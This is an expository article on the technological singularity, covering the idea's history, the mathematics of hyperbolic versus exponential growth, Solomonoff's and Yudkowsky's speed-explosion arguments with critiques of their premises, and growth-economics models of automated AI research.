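# Accelerating Intelligence and Subjective Time: Finite-Time Singularity or Ever-Receding Horizon

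## What "singularity" means, and the two pictures of acceleration

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point in time at which machines that help design better machines push technical progress past anything unaided people can follow or foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a quantity has no finite value, such as $x = 0$ for $1/x$. Some writers on technology use it in this mathematical sense, while others mean only a break from what came before. The difference matters for two questions. The first is whether progress could become infinite by a fixed date if intelligence speeds up the making of more intelligence. The second is whether that date would ever arrive by the clock of the minds doing the work, if they also think faster.

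### Where the idea came from

An early use of "singularity" in discussing accelerating technological change appears in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and one of the founders of computing, about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark is one sentence long and gives no mechanism or date.

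The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

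The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence, which he considered its essence. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the version of the essay for a NASA symposium, he predicted that the human era would end shortly after such intelligence arrived.

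### Four meanings of one word

The word has since picked up more senses. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine. Four of them matter for a fixed date and a receding one:

- *Accelerating change.* Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Sandberg links this sense with the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
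- *Intelligence explosion.* Smarter systems improve themselves, which makes them smarter still, as in Good's argument.
- *Prediction horizon.* Change becomes so rapid, or the new minds so superior, that people cannot work out what comes next. Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future".
- *Infinite progress.* The rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time.

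Any of the first three could come true without the fourth. Technology could accelerate for centuries and stay finite. An intelligence explosion could run for a few rounds and then stop. Superhuman machines could arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg sketches a case in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below the human level, and people notice little until it passes quickly through the narrow human range and beyond it. One of the five remaining senses on Sandberg's list is close to the opposite of a runaway, since it places the singularity halfway up an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

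The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense of the term, meaning rapid change with unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one in which speed and intelligence both go to infinity. He took the core sense to be Good's loop, which falls between the two and need not lead to infinite speed or intelligence. He also separated the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster minds build faster computers and then run even faster on them. In principle, either could happen without the other. A machine could think a thousand times faster than a person without having better ideas, or have much better ideas while thinking at human speed.

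Executives who used the word in 2026 seldom said which sense they meant. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant that AI could now improve itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compared this with Elon Musk's announcement that the singularity had arrived and the view of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that humanity was only in its foothills. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares entering the singularity to falling through a black hole's event horizon, which the person falling may not notice. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained, fairly, that none of the executives had defined the term. Still, all of these remarks concern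 self-improvement, loss of control or loss of foresight, and none requires any quantity to become infinite.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Strictly exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, although people use "exponential" for anything that grows alarmingly fast, and Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway". Growth that does reach infinity at a finite date is of a different kind, and a small example shows the difference.

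A quantity that starts at 1 and grows linearly gains the same amount in every period, say 1 every ten years. If it grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor in every period, say 2 every ten years. A third possibility is that the first doubling takes ten years, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before: five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. The first four doublings then finish at 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 years. Each doubling takes half of the time left before year 20, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that year. A smooth curve through these points is $20/(20-t)$, where $t$ is the time in years. This curve is a hyperbola, so this type of growth is called hyperbolic.

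| Year | Linear: adds 1 per decade | Exponential: doubles every decade | Hyperbolic: doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.99 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 100 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

For the first ten years, an observer could hardly tell the curves apart. The exponential curve passes a thousand at year 100 and a million at year 200, and it stays finite at every date. The hyperbolic curve passes a million about ten minutes before the end of year 20, and its next doubling takes five minutes.

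One equation covers all three cases. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is the quantity, the left-hand side is the rate at which it increases, and $k$ is a positive constant. With $r = 0$ the rate never changes and growth is linear. With $r = 1$ a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast, which is exactly enough to keep its doubling time constant, so growth is exponential. With any $r$ above 1 growth is hyperbolic and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola in the example has $r = 2$ and $k = 1/20$: a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast, and so needs half the time to double again.

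The equation leaves out growth that is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time therefore produces a singularity only if it shrinks fast enough.

### What a model with an infinity is good for

Sandberg commented on the last of the nine meanings, infinite progress: "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". Ord, an Oxford philosopher, was unsure in 2026 whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. That leaves the question of why people write equations in which one does.

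Sandberg found that economists who publish growth models usually seem to choose equations for the growth of knowledge that rule out explosive growth in advance. One justification, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow, is that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time.

Sandberg replied that this is too much to expect of a model, because it requires the model to hold for all time. Exponential growth fails that test too. Bacteria in a dish double on schedule until the food runs low, so the full curve is S-shaped, but doubling is still a good description of the first few hours. Ord explains the flattening by an extra term in the equation, for an effect such as overcrowding, that is tiny at first but dominates as the quantity nears its ceiling. A hyperbola may have a similar ceiling. Suppose growth in the example stops abruptly at one million. The hyperbola is then right for all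 but the last ten minutes of the twenty years, and over a millionfold range, while the exponential that matched it at year 10 gives a value of 4. A real ceiling would spoil the fit more gradually, but a model can still be good over a very large range of sizes even if it is good for only a short time.

Physicists are used to singularities. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain them, and Sandberg takes them as signs of where the theories stop applying, not as reasons to discard the theories. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, list several more examples, including a coin spinning down on a table. The coin rattles faster as it settles, and in the idealised equations the rattle becomes infinitely fast at a definite moment. A real coin stops at about that moment. Johansen and Sornette fitted a curve of this kind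 to the world's population. They said that an infinite population is impossible, and that singularities in such models "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The date in the equation is still meaningful because it gives a time before which some process missing from the equation has to take over.

This defence is limited because the equation alone doesn't specify what the missing process is or how soon it acts. If the ceiling lies just above the present level, a hyperbola that fits the past closely is useless as a forecast. Ord expects hyperbolic growth to break down earlier than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

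### A fixed date, or a horizon that recedes

In the first picture, better machines shorten the time needed to make the next improvement, and the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many improvements fit in before a particular date. Chalmers gives a version in which each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and the whole infinite series is over within four calendar years. The date is measured on the outside clock, which is the ordinary calendar time of people who do not speed up. For them, more growth happens in the final minutes than in all the years before. Physical limits may stop the acceleration early, but the old pattern must still have given way to something else by that date.

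In the second picture, the minds doing the work speed up along with it and never reach the singularity by their own clock. This inside clock counts time by the amount of thinking done, so it runs further and further ahead of the calendar. Suppose the hyperbolic quantity in the example is speed of thought. Each doubling takes half as many calendar years as the one before, but the minds think twice as fast during it, so every doubling contains the same amount of thinking. Because infinitely many doublings remain, the singularity is always infinitely far away by the inside clock. Sandberg mentions a cosmological theory with the same structure, the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point, in which a collapsing universe reaches a state of infinite information. The collapse takes a finite time on a physical clock but an infinite subjective time. A looser version of the receding horizon needs no infinity,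 only that the limit of what people can foresee moves ahead as they advance. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, describes technological progress in much this way, as a smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

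## The argument that faster minds shorten every step

By 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who studied how machines could learn from data, had worked out equations for the first picture, in which each round of progress takes less time than the one before. They were part of a forecast in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which laid out seven milestones for the field and estimated how quickly each would follow the last.

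### Solomonoff's milestones

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that opened the modern phase of AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | about the same time as C |
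| E | Near-human problem solving in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | a few years after C and D |
| F | A capacity near that of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
| G | A capacity many times that of the community | about 11 years after F |

Solomonoff thought B was the bottleneck because few people were working on general theory and commercial success was drawing graduate students away from it. Nobody had come close to C either. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had done well on several kinds of problem, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

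The runaway comes between F and G. Human computer scientists had been halving the cost of computing about every four years. If machines doubled the size of the research community, Solomonoff reasoned, the halving time should itself halve, to two years. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial scientists, who cut the cost faster still. In symbols,

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

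where $c$ is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. $R$ is yearly spending on the machines, on a scale where $R=1$ buys the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. $A$ is $\ln 2/4$, which gives the four-year halving when $c$ stays at 1. Together the two equations give

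$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R$$

Once $c$ is large, the squared term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic with $r=2$. The community then reaches infinite size in finite time for any positive budget. This takes about four and a half years with $R=1$, 11 years with $R=0.1$ and 21.5 years with $R=0.01$, so cutting the budget a hundredfold adds only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand of them would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to 100 million. Spending ten million a year after that ($R=0.1$) puts the "infinity point" 11 years later, in about 2036. He did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He suspected that the equations would break down near that point, because the cost of computing had kept falling only through radically new technologies,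 from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for the ones not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". But he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years, which he took as Milestone G.

In Solomonoff's account, "future shock" follows G. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aircraft, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. A community a hundred times as large might produce that much in a single year. Solomonoff hoped the machines could explain each new technology and predict the effects of using it, and he thought people would be foolish to use a technology they could not understand at all. He was not certain that people would use the predictions wisely.

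Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion and adds in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The population explosion is closer to the equations, in which ten thousand machines at human speed provide the same research capacity as one machine ten thousand times faster. In practice the two may differ a good deal. Solomonoff added as an afterthought that one large machine would achieve much more than the same hardware split into separate scientists, because its parts could share everything they knew.

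### Two years, one year, six months

In November 1996 the economist Robin Hanson argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, that intelligence might become so much harder to improve that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his work on the dangers of AI, replied with a four-line argument that speed alone would be enough. Computer power doubles every two years, wrote Yudkowsky (1996) in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He inferred that it doubles every two *subjective* years, measured by the thinking time of whoever does the research, and goes to infinity four years after computers match human researchers. "All you need is recursive Moore's Law", he concluded, referring to the trend that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years.

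The sum behind the four years is short. The first doubling needs two years of research by minds at human speed, so it takes two calendar years. The minds then move to the new hardware and think twice as fast, so the next two years of research take one calendar year. The one after that takes six months:

$$S = 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots$$

Doubling every term gives $2S = 4 + 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots$, which is $4 + S$, so $S = 4$.

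Two days after the exchange, Yudkowsky announced a web page on the subject in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). Another message that month, *Nanotechnology*, used eighteen-month doublings, which bring the total down to three years. The brain was thought to need $10^{17}$ operations a second, and computers managed $10^{12}$. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding three years for the runaway gave him a date of roughly 2025. That date has passed without computing power becoming infinite. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the web page obsolete and gave up both the estimate and the argument from hardware trends. The date was only a guess about when the sum would start, and Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide to that because finding the right algorithms was harder.

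### Five premises

The sum itself depends on five premises:

1. Computing speed doubles after a fixed amount of research.
2. Accelerated minds do all of that research.
3. Faster hardware makes those minds faster in proportion.
4. No step waits on anything slower.
5. The doublings never stop.

In each row of the table after the first, one premise fails and the others hold as far as they can.

| Case | Calendar years for successive doublings | Infinite speed after |
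|---|---|---|
| All five premises hold | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |
| (1) Each doubling takes 50% more research than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | 8 years |
| (1) Each doubling takes twice as much research as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | never |
| (2) Unaccelerated people do a tenth of the research | 2, 1.1, 0.65, 0.43 … levelling off at 0.2 | never |
| (3) Thinking speed grows as the square root of hardware speed | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 … | 6.8 years |
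| (4) Each doubling also needs a month of manufacturing | 2.08, 1.08, 0.58, 0.33 … levelling off at 0.08 | never |
| (5) The doublings stop after the tenth | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | never |

**A fixed amount of research.** Hanson (1996), replying on the same thread, objected that Yudkowsky had given no argument for the step from "two years" to "two subjective years". The historical record can't supply one, because as long as people do the research, calendar years and years of thinking pass together, and a trend in one is also a trend in the other.

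William Kitchen (1996), another reader on that thread, thought the step was probably wrong. He pointed out that chip designers already had simulators, layout programs and other tools that improved with every generation of computers, and that there were many more designers than a few decades earlier. Yet the doubling time had not collapsed. If more and more effort went into each doubling, then a doubling does not take a fixed amount of research. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce a curve much like the existing one, with a constant but perhaps shorter doubling time. Two years later, in an exchange that appears in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson similarly doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

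This is a serious objection, though headcount is an imperfect test. Twice as many researchers may get less than twice as much done because they duplicate work and wait for one another, a problem that one researcher at double speed does not have. The total time can also stay finite even if research gets somewhat harder. Suppose each doubling takes $g$ times as much research as the last and makes the minds $s$ times as fast. Each step then lasts $g/s$ times as long as the one before, and the total is $2/(1-g/s)$ years, provided that $g$ is smaller than $s$. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, as Kitchen expected. If $g$ is larger, every step takes longer than the last, which is the possibility Hanson had raised.

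**Accelerated minds do all the work.** The version of the argument that Hanson quoted in 1998 supposes that "some of the scientists and technicians are computers", but a finite-time singularity requires computers to do all the research. If people have to do a tenth of the research for each doubling, and the rest has to wait for them, their share takes 0.2 years however fast the machines become. The time between doublings then levels off at about ten weeks. Growth is ten times faster than before, but it is still exponential, so there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

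The argument assumes that faster hardware makes minds think faster. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, doubted that users were getting much benefit from faster chips even in 1996. On the same thread as Kitchen, he complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, that large programs used up the gains, and that a home computer two generations old had started in about a second (Leitl 1996). He was describing desktop software, but an artificial mind could have the same trouble if its speed depended on moving data rather than on raw arithmetic. Even if thinking speed grows only as the square root of hardware speed, the total rises only from four years to less than seven. A ceiling on thinking speed would do more harm, because every doubling of the hardware from then on would take equally long.

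In *Re: Singularity in 18 months?*, Jones (1999), an engineer at a rocket company, noted that silicon wafers take several weeks to go through a fabrication plant, even for a prototype. Jones concluded that an AI-driven runaway would probably double no faster than once a month, and that human labour would likely slow the building of any quicker plant. A fixed delay per doubling rules out infinite speed in finite time, but monthly doublings would still multiply speed by 4,096 in a year.

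**Doublings without end.** Chalmers grants that the doublings can't continue forever if current physical theories are right, or even if energy is merely finite. A limit that comes late hardly affects the date. After ten doublings, the minds think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they think about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. A limit after only two or three doublings would matter much more.

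### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

Yudkowsky returned to the argument twelve years later, after a critic told him that Moore's law must already be self-reinforcing because chip engineers use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how the pace of progress would change if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had nothing newer than computers from 1998, or if they had sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that it would change very little, with a doubling taking perhaps seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. As far as he knew, Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing, so he did not think computing was holding the engineers back.

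A former Intel employee commenting as Jed, who had run an AI laboratory in the company's process engineering area, disagreed. Jed wrote that finding the slowest paths on a chip and checking the fixes depends on physical simulation, and that the quality of a simulation usually depends on the available computing power. Jed thought the design cycle might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known Intel relied so heavily on such simulations.

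But Jed's account does not justify the four-year sum. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developing that process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which faster computers would not speed up. Jed also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The extra computing power had gone into harder designs. If the amount of thinking required of engineers grew in the same way, faster engineers would keep up with the difficulty but finish no sooner.

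In the second half of his test Yudkowsky put the engineers themselves on the chips, as software copies of human minds, together with their customers, their investors and everyone else on the planet. Robots gave them hands and eyes that sped up as well. If $y$ is the amount of thinking done so far and computer speed is $e^y$, in suitable units, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

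and $y$ goes to infinity at the finite time $C$. This is the smooth form of the four-year sum. With a doubling for every two years of thought it gives $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9 years, because the engineers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

If these engineers were given chips from six doublings ahead, but not the knowledge of how to make them, their progress by the calendar would become 64 times as fast. Temporary stalls would shorten by the same factor, so an obstacle that took the engineers ten years of thought to overcome would hold up people outside for about eight weeks. Yudkowsky saw the contrast with the real Intel as the difference between a weak feedback loop and a strong one. He also called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and Hanson commented that the model left out items found in even the simplest standard growth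 models.

### Faster minds and better minds

Yudkowsky had already told Hanson in 1998 that "recursive Moore's Law" did not describe a plausible future. He defended it as a lower bound because it leaves out any gain in intelligence. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects, which Yudkowsky had to address before anyone should accept it as a lower bound. Hanson's logic was right, because a model that omits one factor that would speed progress and several that would slow it could err in either direction.

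Still, the omitted accelerator may be large. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a human does in 95, so extra speed is no substitute for a better mind. This is why Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion. Only the intelligence explosion depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

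His four-year example combines gains in speed and intelligence, but the finite date comes entirely from the speed. If speed did not double, the same machines would become 10% more intelligent every two calendar years. Their intelligence would double in about fourteen and a half years and would never become infinite. Greater intelligence might still help with the first premise, because if each doubling of speed is harder to achieve than the last, more intelligent designers may keep the research it requires from growing.

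Speed can also make up for a shortage of intelligence. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, levelling off about 21% above the starting point. He thinks a limited increase like this, combined with a large increase in speed, would still have some of the effects of an explosion. Chalmers later imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. Fitting five years of thought into one second requires a speed-up of about 160 million times, or about 27 doublings, but doesn't require any single thought to be better.

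## Which growth laws reach infinity by a fixed date

Yudkowsky's four-year sum belongs to a family of growth laws. In its smooth version, computing speed grows at a rate proportional to its own square, or $dA/dt = kA^r$ with $r=2$. Other laws in the family never reach infinity on the outside clock, though some of them still grow faster than any exponential.

### Solving the power law

For $r=2$, divide both sides of the equation by $A^2$ and integrate from the starting value $A_0$:

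$$\frac{1}{A_0} - \frac{1}{A} = kt, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1-kA_0t}$$

The denominator shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero at $t^* = 1/(kA_0)$, where $kA_0$ is the initial proportional growth rate. A quantity that starts out growing at 5% a year therefore becomes infinite after 20 years, as in the earlier example $20/(20-t)$.

The same steps work for every exponent except 1, and give

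$$A(t) = A_0\left[1-(r-1)g_0t\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

where $g_0$ is again the growth rate at the start. If $r$ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at $t^* = 1/((r-1)g_0)$, and $A$ is infinite there. If $r$ is below 1, the bracket gets larger with time and $A$ rises only as a power of $t$. With $r=1/2$ it eventually grows like $t^2$, and with $r=-1$ like the square root of $t$. The growth rate then falls forever, although $A$ still passes every level in the end. Between the two cases lies $r=1$, with $A = A_0e^{kt}$.

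The closer the exponent is to 1, the later the date. With the same 5% starting growth rate, infinity comes after 10 years if $r=3$, 40 years if $r=1.5$, 200 years if $r=1.1$ and 2,000 years if $r=1.01$. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through this limit in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He wrote the exponent as $(n+1)/n$, which puts the singularity at $t=n$ when the starting growth rate is 1. As $n$ increases, the singularity comes later, and it disappears only in the limit where the exponent is exactly 1.

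If the exponent is below 1, running the growth law backwards makes $A$ zero at a definite date in the past. Sandberg reports that the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen ruled out exponents below 1 for this reason, as well as those above 1, and concluded that knowledge can only grow exponentially. Sandberg's objection to requiring a model to hold for all time applies here too.

### A test that works for any growth law

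Nothing guarantees that a real feedback loop follows a power law. Ord therefore replaces $kA^r$ with an arbitrary function $f(A)$, which has to stay positive so that $A$ never stalls. While $A$ climbs by a small amount $dA$, the time that passes is $dA/f(A)$. The time for the whole climb to infinity is the sum of these pieces:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

There is a singularity at $t^*$ if and only if the integral converges, meaning that it has a finite value. For $f(A)=kA^2$ the integral is $1/(kA_0)$, the same date as before. For $f(A)=kA$ it diverges, because every doubling takes the same time and there are infinitely many of them.

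The interesting case is $f(A) = A\log A$, with natural logarithms and a starting value above 1. The proportional growth rate is $\log A$, which rises without limit as $A$ grows, so $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time to reach a level $A$ is

$$\int_{A_0}^{A} \frac{dA'}{A'\log A'} = \log\log A - \log\log A_0$$

and this has no upper limit either, although it increases extremely slowly. The solution is $A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$, an exponential of an exponential. Starting from $A_0 = e$, or about 2.7, the quantity passes $10^{100}$ at $t = 5.4$, yet it is finite at every date.

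If $A$ grows at the rate $A \log A$, it never reaches infinity in finite time, because its doubling times shrink too slowly. Starting from $A = 2$, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, so the $n$th takes roughly $1/n$, and the sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots$ grows without bound. If the rate is $A(\log A)^2$ instead, the doubling times shrink roughly as $1/n^2$. Their sum is finite, so there is a singularity.

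| Growth law $f(A)$ | $A$ grows roughly like | Infinite at a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{A}$ | $t^2$ | no |
| $A$ | $e^t$ | no |
| $A\log A$ | $e^{e^t}$ | no |
| $A(\log A)^2$ | $e^{1/(t^*-t)}$ | yes |
| $A^{1.001}$ | $1/(t^*-t)^{1000}$ | yes |
| $A^2$ | $1/(t^*-t)$ | yes |
| $e^A$ | $-\log(t^*-t)$ | yes |

The last row is the law for how much thinking Yudkowsky's engineers do on chips. It lags behind every hyperbola until the final moment but still reaches infinity. No exact borderline separates the "no" rows from the "yes" rows. Multiplying $A\log A$ by $\log\log A$ gives a triple exponential and no singularity, multiplying again by $\log\log\log A$ gives a quadruple exponential, and so on. Raising the last factor in any of these to a power above 1 produces a singularity.

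Kurzweil thought that some real growth would follow $A\log A$. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, he reasoned that doubling the number of people on the internet doubles the number served, while the network's value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. Ord argues similarly that each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many there are, because they learn a little from one another. Both arguments are plausible but fragile, because growth falls below exponential if ideas get even slightly harder to find as a power of $A$. Kurzweil chose this law partly to avoid infinity, which he found hard to reconcile with a finite world.

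Economists often state the threshold as an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when $A$ rises by 1%. For the power law, the elasticity is $r$. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an elasticity above 1 with outside inputs held constant "self-sustaining acceleration", and distinguish it from reaching infinity in finite time. For example, when the pace of improvement is $A\log A$, the elasticity is $1 + 1/\log A$, which is above 1 at every level, so growth accelerates forever without outside help but never reaches infinity in finite time.

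### How growth economics arrives at an exponent

The power law becomes more than a convenient formula when a theory of research supplies its exponent. In semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, technology improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is the productivity of each. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work side by side. If $\lambda=1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the work done. If $\lambda=3/4$, doubling it multiplies the work done by only about 1.7, because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time $A$ doubles, the percentage improvement a given group of researchers can make in a year falls by a factor of $2^{\beta}$.

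With a fixed number of researchers, $r$ is $1-\beta$, so for any positive $\beta$ growth is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population, and therefore the number of researchers, to grow.

AI could make that supply grow much faster. Suppose the researchers are programs and $A$ is the efficiency with which they use computing power. Doubling $A$ then doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, so $L=CA$, where $C$ is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

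$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If $C$ stays constant, this is the power law with $r = 1+\lambda-\beta$. It has a singularity when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, when the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated $\beta$ for a range of fields, assuming $\lambda=1$. Their estimate for computer chips was 0.2, the lowest among their case studies of particular technologies apart from one of two estimates for cotton. That makes $r=1.8$. Each doubling takes about 1.15 times as much research as the last, well below the factor of two at which growth would be exponential. Starting from the historical growth rate of 35% a year, the equation reaches infinity in $1/(0.8 \times 0.35)$, or about 3.6 years.

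For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses $\lambda=3/4$ and $\beta=2.4$, which makes $r=-0.65$. Starting from the same 35% a year, $A$ only doubles in those 3.6 years. After ten years it is about 3.2 times its starting value, and the growth rate is still falling. This second calculation is hypothetical, since productivity across the economy does not multiply researchers the way more efficient AI software does. It shows what would happen if AI were as hard to improve as technology in general.

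It is hard to measure $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, but the test only requires knowing which is larger. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of technology. So $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ exactly when technology has grown faster than the effort behind it. Chips meet this condition, since the technology has grown by 35% a year and research effort by about 7%. The economy does not, since productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year and research effort by more than 4%. Cunningham and colleagues propose applying the test to AI research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of all the labour and computing power used to improve it.

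A more basic doubt about treating $\lambda$ as a constant is that it implies each doubling of the number of researchers speeds progress by the same factor, even when there are already billions of them. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls this implausible because research can only be divided into so many useful tasks that people or machines can do at once. It still expects that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

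The choice of formula matters a great deal here. As an alternative, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers and leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas. Ten million times as many researchers then raise growth to about 20% a year, some 13 times the usual 1.5%. Put $L=CA$ into that formula and the result is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A\log(CA)$$

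with $\theta$ a constant. This is the doubly exponential law again, which has no singularity. If ideas also get harder to find, so that a positive $\beta$ returns, growth is eventually slower than exponential.

Computing power may not stay constant either, and its growth would make a singularity more likely. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a model in which progress in one research sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. These two feedback loops can overcome diminishing returns together even if neither does alone. In their simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

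### Self-improvement without an economy

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, leaves out population, capital and output altogether. AI has a level $A$, its engineer has intelligence $I$, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kIA$$

While the engineer is human, the engineer's intelligence $I$ is constant and the level of AI, $A$, grows exponentially. Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a crude stand-in for $A$, assumes it doubles every 18 months, and puts human intelligence at a hundred times the machine level of 2019. AI then reaches the human level after about ten years. When it replaces the human engineer, $I$ becomes $A$ and the equation becomes $dA/dt = kA^2$. Under this equation, $A$ reaches infinity a little over two years later, around 2030. Kendiukhov offers the date as an illustration and thinks it is, if anything,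 too early.

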